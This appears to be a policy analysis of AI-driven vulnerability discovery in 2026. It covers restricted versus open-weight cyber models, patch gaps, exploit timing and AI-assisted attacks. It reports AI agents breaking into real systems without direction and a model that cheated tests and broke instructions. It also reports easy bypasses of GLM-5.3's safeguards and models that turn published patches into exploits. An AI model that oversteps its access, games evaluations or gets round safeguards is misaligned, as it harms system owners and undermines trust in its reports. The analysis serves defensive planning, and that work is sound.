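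New code is the main reason to doubt that the number of flaws will approach zero. Language models now write much of it, and if they let developers produce code faster than anyone can review it, developers may also add flaws faster. If developers add 50 flaws a year to a program and defenders remove a tenth of all its flaws each year, the number of flaws will settle at 500, where defenders remove as many as developers add. If defenders remove half each year, it will settle at 100. If AI tools then double the amount of new code without making it safer, the number will rise to 200, even though defenders will be fixing twice as many flaws a year as before.

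In this example, halving the number of new flaws helps as much as doubling the share that defenders remove. Developers can reduce the number of new flaws by using memory-safe languages, which rule out whole classes of mistake, or by scanning code before they release it. Lohn and Jackson's model is also most favourable to defence when code is scanned before release. A flaw caught at that stage never reaches users, so nobody has to install a patch and attackers get no published fix to study.

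## How long defenders keep their head start

If code is already in use, defenders have to find its flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed before attackers have an equally good model. Premise 4 is that they can do this, and the models released in 2026 allow a first test of it.

### The releases of 2026

| Date | Model | Who could use it | Days since 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Selected partners | 0 |
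| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | Anyone, with filters on cyber work | 63 |
| 16 June | GLM-5.2 | Anyone, as open weights | 70 |
| 14 August | GLM-5.3 | Selected security partners first | 129 |
| About 28 August | GLM-5.3 | Anyone, as open weights | 143 |

Fable 5 belonged to the same class as Mythos Preview, but its filters on cyber work hindered honest users as well as attackers. In June, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 worldwide because the US government had blocked foreign access to it, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*. In late August, Anthropic was still only planning to let vetted security teams use Mythos-class models to triage and validate vulnerabilities.

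GLM-5.3 comes from the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards.

Those safeguards were weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. They wrote that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic has a commercial interest in making a rival's model look dangerous, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, had already called GLM-5.3 the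 most cyber-capable open-weight model.

### Estimates of the open-weight delay

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can exploit vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the head start in this skill lasted at most 143 days.

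In a session with Anthropic's researchers, GLM-5.3 found several vulnerabilities in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. Its benchmark scores should be interpreted with some caution, though. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular, a company that tests AI models, saw it succeed at multistage attacks but break instructions in separate tests.

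Other evaluators measure the delay in months. They find the closed model that an open-weight model matches and count the time between the two releases. CAISI, for example, found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so it was four months behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British AI Security Institute (AISI), uses a similar method. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, uses the group's index of cyber ability.

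| Source | What it compares | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, cited by Lbath and colleagues | GLM-5.3 with the best American models | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on Epoch's index | 6 to 7 |
| Lbath and colleagues | Scores on twelve security benchmarks since 2024 | About 8 |
| Lbath and colleagues | First documented use on real software, with most results right | About 10 |
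| Lbath and colleagues | The same, with results as reliable as an expert's | About 14 |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this test as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Open-weight models from most of 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind, so the gap had narrowed. But AISI ran these tests before GLM-5.3 existed, and warned that the results couldn't be used to predict how soon an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview.

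The size of the advance Mythos Preview made may also explain why CAISI and Barry disagree about GLM-5.3. If GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview, it is four months behind. If it scores slightly lower, its nearest match could be a closed model from February, which would put it six months behind.

Lbath and colleagues measured the longest delays in the table differently from the others, counting from the first documented case of an AI system finding real vulnerabilities without help to the first documented case of an open-weight model doing the same. People need time to try a new model, check its findings and publish them, so attackers could have had the ability well before the second date. These figures are therefore upper bounds on defenders' head start.

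DeepSeek V4-Pro shows how large the difference can be. It produced the expert-level result in October 2026, but AISI's comparison implies it came out around April. If it could already do the work then, the delay was about eight months instead of fourteen, which matches the benchmark estimate. The bound isn't certain, however, because the first system may also have had the ability for a while before anyone documented it, which would make the true delay longer.

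By early November, Lbath and colleagues had documented expert precision on flaws in code that experts have examined for years, but only with restricted models. By that measure, defenders still had their head start after seven months, although GLM-5.3 may have had the ability since August without anyone publishing proof.

Measures of general ability give similar or shorter delays. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind. But few people can run the largest open models themselves. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the setup Mozilla lists for running it has at least 64 specialised processors. Models that fit on one server are further behind.

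Attackers who can't run such a model can pay someone else to host it. The testing company Vals had models try to break into simulated company networks, and reported that an attempt cost $2 to $3 with an open DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak. DeepSeek's model completed 73% of the objectives and OpenAI's about 81%, according to Mediafax's Romanian news report *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where DeepSeek's model reached 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's reached 27.

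Partners had a newer model by the time GLM-5.3 arrived. According to Z.ai's unverified figures, reported by Baptista and Chen of Reuters, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on CyberGym (84.5 against 83.8) but much lower on ExploitBench (54.4 against 78.0). Each new restricted model gives defenders another head start, but they may begin it with thousands of findings from the last model still unfixed.

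### Whether there was much of a head start

Some researchers think defenders had little head start. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that people could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos. By then, Aisle, the company that had reproduced some of Anthropic's findings with older public models, claimed to outperform Mythos in several tests.

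A reproduction with a small model is strong evidence only if the model had to find the faulty code itself. If a tester shows a small model the three lines of the image library that multiply the dimensions, reserve the memory and copy the data, the model may well spot the overflow. If the tester instead gives it the whole messaging app, it has to pick those three lines out of thousands of files, and it may raise hundreds of false alarms on the way. Only success on the second test shows that an attacker with the small model would probably have found the bug. A careful tester would also show the model the repaired lines, to see whether it reports a flaw there too.

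SecureWorld's *Alert* claimed in its headline that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos at finding bugs, based on a test by the code-scanning company Semgrep that covered only one class of flaw.

Epoch AI separates finding vulnerabilities from exploiting them, and the objection is much more convincing about finding. Its June 2026 analysis, as summarised by jc-aiwiki, put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits. Epoch couldn't tell how much better the model was at finding flaws, because serious CVE records had risen at the organisations it examined but so had spending on the search.

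According to a social media post reproduced by Mediafax, a later paper tried to isolate the effect of access by comparing 13 American firms that had Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese technology firms that couldn't get it. Judging by that comparison, the American firms disclosed about 120% more flaws than they would have without the model. When they were compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms instead, the estimated gain was about 40%. Even that could overstate the model's contribution, because Anthropic chose the 13 firms, and they may have been about to search harder anyway.

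The evidence on exploits is clearer. Anthropic said that every model tested on ExploitBench could trigger the vulnerabilities it was given, but few could get much further. Mythos Preview used 18 of the bugs to run code of its choice, while GPT-5.5 did so with only one, according to the Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench*.

Defenders outside Project Glasswing could therefore have found many flaws with public models from the start. Until August, attackers mainly lacked a comparable ability to exploit them. But an attacker may not need the best exploits. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that most criminal operations aren't held up by any one difficult task, and that a private model good enough to help with many tasks would change them more. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. If Saxe is right about the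 level attackers need, the head start lasted 70 days.

### How long repair takes

Anthropic's two-week average for patching serious bugs would leave plenty of time before August, but that average omits every bug still unpatched in May. The Zero Day Initiative's median of 96 to 119 days covers more vendors and a longer period.

At that pace, a vendor that received a report on 7 April would release a fix between 12 July and 4 August, before GLM-5.3's weights came out. But few reports could go out on the first day. For a median repair to finish by 28 August, the latest the report could arrive was somewhere between 1 and 24 May. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported only about 530 of the nearly 3,900 serious open-source flaws it thought it had found.

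AI hasn't yet made this process much faster. The Zero Day Initiative's median for the most recent quarter was 148 days, the highest in the series, though Lbath and colleagues had data for only six weeks of that quarter, with 28 fixed cases. Chrome has sped up somewhat. Its median for outside reports was 50 days in 2020–2023 and between 36 and 45 days in 2026.

Users then have to install the fix. Lbath and colleagues cite research on 8.4 million vulnerable machines in which silent updates reached half of them in 27 days, while manual updates took 41 days. A vendor that takes 96 days to repair a flaw and updates silently could protect half its users in about 123 days, within the head start. A vendor that takes 119 days and relies on manual updates would need about 160 days, and GLM-5.3's weights would come out before then. The remaining users can take much longer. Verizon reported that organisations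 had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025.

### A calculation of how many flaws get closed

A flaw stops being useful to attackers only when defenders have completed every step. The share of dangerous flaws closed by a given date is

*found* × *validated* × *reported* × *fixed* × *installed*

where each factor is the share of flaws that got through the previous step and also got through this one. The table gives invented figures for a company that scans its own browser and for a group of volunteer libraries. For the libraries, the middle three shares roughly follow Anthropic's figures for serious flaws in May. The last column gives the libraries' total if that step alone worked perfectly.

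| Step | Browser | Libraries | Libraries' total if this step reached 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 50% | 50% | 0.9% |
| Validated | 90% | 30% | 1.5% |
| Reported | 100% | 40% | 1.1% |
| Fixed | 80% | 15% | 3.0% |
| Installed | 90% | 50% | 0.9% |
| **Flaws closed** | **32%** | **0.45%** | |

Doubling any factor doubles the total, so the smallest factor offers the most room for improvement. For the libraries, that factor is fixing. Finding every flaw would raise their total only from 0.45% to 0.9%. The browser company's later steps work well, so a better search would help it most, and finding every flaw would raise its total to 65%.

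In practice the factors affect each other. Suppose Anthropic doubles the share of validated flaws it reports to the libraries, from 40% to 80%, but the volunteers have no extra time. They will fix the same number of flaws as before, so the share of reported flaws that are fixed will fall from 15% to 7.5% and the total will stay at 0.45%.

More time also adds little in this example. If a later deadline lets the volunteers fix 30% of the reported flaws, the total rises to 0.9%. If a funder instead pays people to validate and report every finding, and to write patches good enough that the volunteers can fix 60%, the total rises to 15%, with no change to the search or to how many users install the fixes. These numbers are illustrative, but if the real ones are similar, paying for this work would help the libraries far more than a few more months of restricted access.

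### Making better use of the interval

The calculation counts every dangerous flaw equally, but defenders can start with the worst ones. Lbath and colleagues advise organisations with early access to scan their most exposed code first, though they haven't tested this advice. Suppose a fifth of the flaws account for four fifths of the danger, and maintainers have time to fix 15% of all the flaws. Starting with the most dangerous fifth would remove about 60% of the danger, compared with about 15% if they fixed flaws in random order.

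Exposure depends on who can reach the code. The image library's loader opens files from strangers, so it should rank above the function that reads the user's own settings. The ranking should also depend on how long installation takes. If a hospital pump will need a year to get its update, fixing it in the first week of the head start is more valuable than fixing it in the last. A browser updates faster, so its fix can wait a little.

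Defenders can also do much of the preparation before the model is finished, since a developer can see during training that it is getting better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The developer can agree with maintainers on how to send them reports, learn what each project counts as a security bug, and hire reviewers and patch writers. In the meantime, defenders can use public models to find and fix the easier flaws.

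Anthropic did much of this late. It gave some money to open-source organisations in April, but announced its much larger fund of credits on 21 August, a week after Z.ai presented GLM-5.3. The three tiers of access and the OSS Scanner came in October, when anyone could already download a model that wrote browser exploits about as well as Mythos Preview.

A developer could also time a model's release by the number of completed fixes, but Z.ai set a date. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, contrasts Z.ai's two-week hold with the lasting access restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks might be enough to test safeguards, but even at the average repair speed in Anthropic's May account, it would barely be long enough to fix a serious bug reported on the first day.

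Under a rule based on patching, a developer might keep a model restricted until most users have installed patches for 90% of the confirmed critical flaws in a list of projects. The list would have to be chosen in advance, because otherwise every new scan would change which flaws counted. The developer could still release sooner by confirming fewer flaws, so someone else should confirm them. One reason to require 90% rather than 100% is that a single unresponsive maintainer could otherwise delay the release indefinitely.

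### Why one developer's delay doesn't bind others

No such rule would have delayed GLM-5.3. Anthropic's restrictions apply only to the use of its own models, and Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on its own cyber exercises and didn't need Anthropic's permission to publish it. Z.ai also wasn't the only developer making progress. Before GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, Kimi K3, had already scored 32% on ExploitBench in CAISI's test, ahead of GLM-5.2.

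A government can restrict the companies under its authority, as Washington did with Fable 5, but this may send customers to foreign models with weaker safeguards. The South China Morning Post described the suspension as an opening for Chinese competitors.

Other developers may still copy the practice voluntarily. Z.ai gave selected partners access first and described this in language that Baptista and Chen compared to Anthropic's. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told them he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously cited safety in public as a reason to delay releasing open weights. If several developers have equally capable models and each plans to wait for fixes, defenders have until the first of them releases its model.

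## Whether attackers have gained from the same models

Premise 5, the claim that the defensive work doesn't help attackers more than it protects users, depends largely on what happens after each fix becomes public. Attackers can study the patches that fix the flaws defenders have found, and since late August 2026 they have been able to use GLM-5.3 to do so.

### The patch gap

When the volunteer publishes the overflow check for her image library, attackers can use the changed line to find the flaw. The messaging app stays vulnerable until its makers adopt the new version of the library and its users install the updated app. The time between when a fix is published and when users install it is called the patch gap.

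In open-source projects, the gap often starts before users can install a fix, because developers add it to the public code first and release it later. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026), Xiao, Abbott and colleagues looked at 18 Firefox fixes and found a median wait of 19 days for the release. Firefox's developers normally keep detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). During that time, the public can see the changed code but not the explanation of the flaw.

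Experts used to take weeks to turn a fix into an exploit, particularly if they had only compiled programs to compare. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's fix. In 2020 Mandiant, now Google's incident-response unit, analysed 25 vulnerabilities that were exploited after a fix was released and found that 16 had taken a month or more to exploit. If a model can turn a fix into an exploit in a day, users lose most of the time they had to update.

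### Experiments with published fixes

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured how quickly models could turn a software fix into an exploit for the flaw it repaired. They chose fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from websites. Each model received the changed code, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It had no internet access and wasn't given the private bug report or the developers' test for the flaw. The model first had to crash the old version without crashing the new one, then write an exploit that read a secret file the engine shouldn't be able to reach.

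The researchers also used 21 fixes to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, whose source code Microsoft doesn't publish. In this test, an exploit had to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. The table compares Mythos Preview with Anthropic's best public model at the time, which the researchers ran with its safeguards turned off.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
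|---|---|---|
| Firefox flaws crashed, out of 18 | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox exploits | 2 | 8 |
| Windows flaws crashed, out of 21 | 15 | 18 |
| Windows exploits | 0 | 8 |

Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Users would have waited 18 days for the release that fixed the first of those flaws. The Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated attacks on 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14. Administrators may need to stop using such ratings to decide which updates can wait.

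An attacker would still have had a lot of work to do. The Firefox tests used only the JavaScript engine, which the full browser runs inside further layers of protection. The Windows flaws only help someone who can already run programs on the machine. Attackers also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, none of which the study measured.

In October, researchers at Epoch AI tested the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on the full Firefox browser. It produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. According to a Russian news report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), the model knew which release it was attacking and could read code changes published since then. It picked out the security fixes itself and needed 12 to 48 hours per release. Opening the resulting web page in that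 release would have exposed the files on the user's computer.

The published fixes supplied only part of each attack. To escape the isolated process that displays web pages, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, also found and used a serious unpublished flaw (a zero-day). Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it, so anyone repeating the attack would need another way out. Mozilla had already searched Firefox in the spring with Mythos Preview, a restricted model, but either that search missed the flaw or later code introduced it.

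Epoch AI spent about $100,000 trying the same thing on Chrome and failed. In a separate Anthropic test, Kumari reports, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a Chrome exploit for $20.40, but the testers had told it about two known flaws to combine. The results suggest choosing suitable flaws can be much harder than exploiting them.

### Getting fixes installed

Verizon found that organisations had fully remediated only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, which is especially worrying because attackers were already using these flaws. One forgotten server is enough to keep an organisation from fully remediating a flaw, so the figure doesn't mean that 74% of machines were vulnerable, but an attacker may need only that one server.

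Automatic updates help, though faster exploits can cancel much of the benefit. The table shows the average number of days that a machine lacks the fix while attackers have an exploit. It uses the earlier figures for how long manual and silent updates take to reach half of all machines, and assumes that the same fraction of the remaining machines updates each day. The five-day row is invented.

| Time to update half of all machines | Exploit ready 30 days after release | Exploit ready after 1 day |
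|---|---|---|
| 41 days (manual) | 36 days | 58 days |
| 27 days (silent) | 18 days | 38 days |
| 5 days | 0.1 days | 6 days |

If attackers take one day instead of 30, users who switch from manual to silent updates are about as safe as they were before. To make them safer, updates have to get much faster. Some organisations already update this quickly. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for managing updates, typically offers a patch to 90% of an organisation's machines within seven days and forces them to restart on day 11.

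Firefox fixes become public weeks before they are released, so installing updates instantly wouldn't protect users in the meantime. Mozilla therefore now makes small releases roughly weekly instead of monthly. Epoch AI also advises developers not to fix several flaws at the same time if an attacker could combine them.

Companies that build the image library into their products can use tools that propose each new version automatically. In research that Lbath and colleagues cite, projects accepted 65% of automated security updates, and 3% broke the build. A company could therefore adopt most updates after running its tests, without waiting for an engineer to notice each one.

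Hospital pumps and industrial controllers often have fixed maintenance dates, so a public patch can leave them exposed for months. This matters for premise 5 because, in Rescorla's formula, costlier attacks after a fix make publishing harder to justify. If faster exploits raise that cost from $500,000 to $2 million in the earlier example, the chance of rediscovery needed to justify publishing rises from 20% to 50%. The same models also make attackers more likely to find the flaw, so the actual chance of rediscovery rises along with the threshold. Publishing the fix is probably still right for a browser that updates in days, but this is much less clear for a pump that updates once a year.

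### Three measures of attack speed

These experiments suggest that attacks should now come much sooner after fixes. Lbath and colleagues checked this against public data, including the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's catalogue | Median time from CVE record to listing, for flaws listed within 90 days | 2 to 5 days in every year since 2022 |
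| VulnCheck | Share exploited by the day of disclosure | Flat |
| Mandiant | Mean time from patch to first observed attack | 63 days in 2018–2019, 5 in 2023, about −7 in 2025 |

All three results can be right, even though Mandiant's seems to contradict the other two. Its average is negative because attackers used some flaws before a patch existed. Suppose attackers first exploit one flaw 50 days before its patch and four others 2, 3, 4 and 6 days after theirs. The mean is −7 days, but the median is +3. If they had exploited the first flaw 100 days before its patch, the mean would fall to −17 days and the median wouldn't change.

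The three sources also use different start and end dates to measure the delay. CISA lists a flaw when it has reliable evidence of an attack, which may be long after the attack began. In the example, CISA might list the first flaw on the day its CVE record appears, and the catalogue would then show a delay of zero days instead of −50. Each year, between 24% and 30% of listings came on or before the day the CVE record appeared, and this share showed no trend.

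Mandiant's negative average therefore doesn't show that attackers have become faster at turning patches into exploits, because they can't study a patch before it exists. The average had also fallen from 63 days to 5 by 2023, before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software.

None of the three results covers the months after GLM-5.3's weights came out, so they can't show whether that release sped up attacks. Mandiant's latest figure is for 2025, VulnCheck's covers the first half of 2026, and the CISA figures include CVE records only up to mid-July.

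Medians and shares can also stay flat while the number of attacks rises. If attackers exploit twice as many flaws at the same speed, defenders have twice as many to respond to. Google found that the number of disclosed and exploited flaws nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Infobae's *Google detectó hackers que usan IA para fabricar ataques* (2026) reports that Google's count of exploited zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, with a peak of 22 in August. If the 2026 average covers January to August, the other seven months averaged about 9, so most of the rise came from August. GLM-5.3's weights weren't public until the end of that month, so they can't explain most of the peak.

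Some attacks have been very fast. Digital Today reports that attackers used a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in a program called Marimo after less than ten hours. But public exploit code has appeared later in 2026, at a median of 5 days after the CVE record, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025. Lbath and colleagues suggest that the steady timing may mean defenders are handling more flaws, and more severe ones, at the same pace, or that attackers are not yet using AI at scale or in ways that the catalogues capture.

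### Recorded attacks that used AI

Attackers have begun using AI to find new flaws and write exploits for them. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described what Google believed was the first zero-day exploit that criminals had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in an open-source tool for managing computers. The criminals planned to use it on many targets, but mistakes in the attack probably interfered, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Google told the vendor, which fixed the flaw.

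In November, suspected China-linked attackers used AI agents to exploit a new flaw in MONAI Label, a medical-imaging program, and took full control of a university server. No patched release was available when *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported the attack. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agents ran on Cairn, a free security-testing tool, and failed for a day before they broke in. Early scanning should prevent this kind of attack, but a programme that concentrates on the most widely used software could easily leave out specialised tools like MONAI Label.

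Attackers can find vulnerabilities more easily by studying patches than by searching for unknown flaws. In November Google reported finding an exposed server with a system called exploit_agent, which compared popular web applications before and after each patch, wrote exploits and launched them without human involvement. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) says the server also held data stolen from victims, and that the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. Google said it had not seen attackers automate the whole process before. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports Google's explanation that this work suits AI because the model only has to read the two versions and the notes about the change, while a hunt for zero-days covers far more code.

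An attack on the print-management software PaperCut in August shows how little time defenders have to respond. Attackers were already using two flaws in the software as zero-days. Within a day of the flaws' disclosure, researchers had used language models to build working exploits. Four days later, the security company GreyNoise reported that an attacker, probably also using models, had hit hundreds of organisations. The attacker took over a network's main administrator account within minutes of getting in.

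AI can also make it harder to respond to a vulnerability even when no attack succeeds. Before PHP's official patches came out on 21 October, somebody had published a demonstration video and the corrected code, so attackers could compare versions before most users had a patch to install. Afterwards, hundreds of exploits that didn't work appeared online, many of them probably written by AI, and security staff had to check each one.

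Many attackers need neither a new flaw nor a leading model. Lawfare describes an attacker with little apparent skill who gave vague instructions to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and let them look for weaknesses, write exploits and collect data. The article argues that an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer could now do the same. In an intrusion that Google studied, the attacker used an AI coding chatbot to set up automated scanning and password theft in less than six hours. CyberInsider reports that Google's researchers considered the operation's speed and independence new, but not its methods.

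Other attackers break into cloud accounts to use the victims' AI services. Mandiant investigated several such cases, in which the attackers sometimes ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a day. Some criminals resell this access. A vetted account with fewer restrictions would presumably be worth more to them, so companies that run restricted programmes have to protect those accounts too.

In 2026 agents that AI companies, including OpenAI and Meta, were testing also broke into real systems, without any attacker directing them.

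It is much harder to say how much this has added to the harm attackers do. In March Mandiant said it didn't consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. By November the FBI was warning that attackers had been using another free AI tool, ARTEX, against banks, hospitals, governments and other organisations since at least August. Lbath and colleagues still found no source that attributed a measurable share of break-ins to AI agents. Investigators can miss the use of AI because an exploit written by a model can look like any other. But the tools are fairly easy to detect for now because they work quickly rather than stealthily.

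### Two exploited flaws out of 442

VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic, or 0.45%, and takes this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's warnings. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 0.05% and 1.6%. Many of the records are only a few months old, so attacks may still come.

The low number could mean that the fixes worked. If most users had updated before anyone had an exploit, attackers would have had little reason to write one. To test this, researchers would need to know what share of machines had each fix on each day after its release. They could then see whether attackers mostly targeted the flaws that users patched slowly.

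The flaws could also be of little use to attackers. A real bug that crashes a program under unusual settings may not be worth an attacker's time. Independent testers could try to exploit a random sample of the 442 flaws in the software as people normally install it. If they succeeded with only a few, the low number of attacks would be weak evidence of how well the patches had worked.

Attackers may also have exploited more of the flaws without anyone noticing. Companies can look for such attacks with decoy machines that appear to run vulnerable software. Amazon detected early attacks on the PHP flaws this way. Organisations could also search their old logs once they know what an attack on a particular flaw looks like. If a systematic search turned up few additional attacks, this explanation would be less likely.

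Premise 5 also needs a comparison. Researchers could match each of the 442 flaws with one of similar age and severity, in similar software, that someone else found. If attackers exploited the flaws Anthropic found more often, its disclosures might be giving them unusually good leads. For the two flaws that attackers did exploit, it matters whether the first attack came before the fix. If it did, attackers already knew about the flaw, and finding it protected users. If it came afterwards, the patch may have shown them where to look.

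### Unfixed reports as a target

The programmes also leave companies holding vulnerability findings that are worth stealing. By November Anthropic had up to 4,147 confirmed findings that its review firms hadn't reported. Maintainers had received another 4,458 reports for which Anthropic didn't yet know of a patch. Z.ai said in August that it had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects and had publicly disclosed 53, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. It was still notifying the affected projects about the rest.

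A thief who got hold of Anthropic's unreported findings could skip the search and most of the checking. Most of the flaws would probably be useless to him. But if one in a hundred were useful, he would have about 41 zero-days, nearly as many as Google saw all attackers exploit in four months of 2026. He might not have to break into Anthropic, because some maintainers receive their reports by email, and a volunteer's mailbox may be easier to get into.

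The attacks recorded so far seem to have relied on public patches and attackers' own searches, not on stolen reports. But if a large store of reports leaked, attackers could use many flaws at once, while maintainers would have to fix them all without the usual 90 days to do it. Such a leak could undo much of the benefit of a careful programme in a few weeks.

Stolen vulnerability reports are most valuable while attackers can't find the same flaws themselves. Once attackers have an equally good model, they gain less from stealing the reports, but keeping the reports private also protects users less. Companies therefore have a reason to keep the queue of unfixed flaws short both during the head start and after it.

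Sending all the reports to maintainers at once would shorten Anthropic's queue, but it would mostly move the unfixed reports into the maintainers' mailboxes. A company could instead limit its searches to what reviewers and maintainers can handle, and store the details for different projects separately so that one break-in doesn't expose them all. It could also delete findings that nobody will check for months and scan the code again later. Rescanning might be affordable at the OpenBSD search's cost of a few hundred dollars per finding, but it could miss some flaws that the first scan found.
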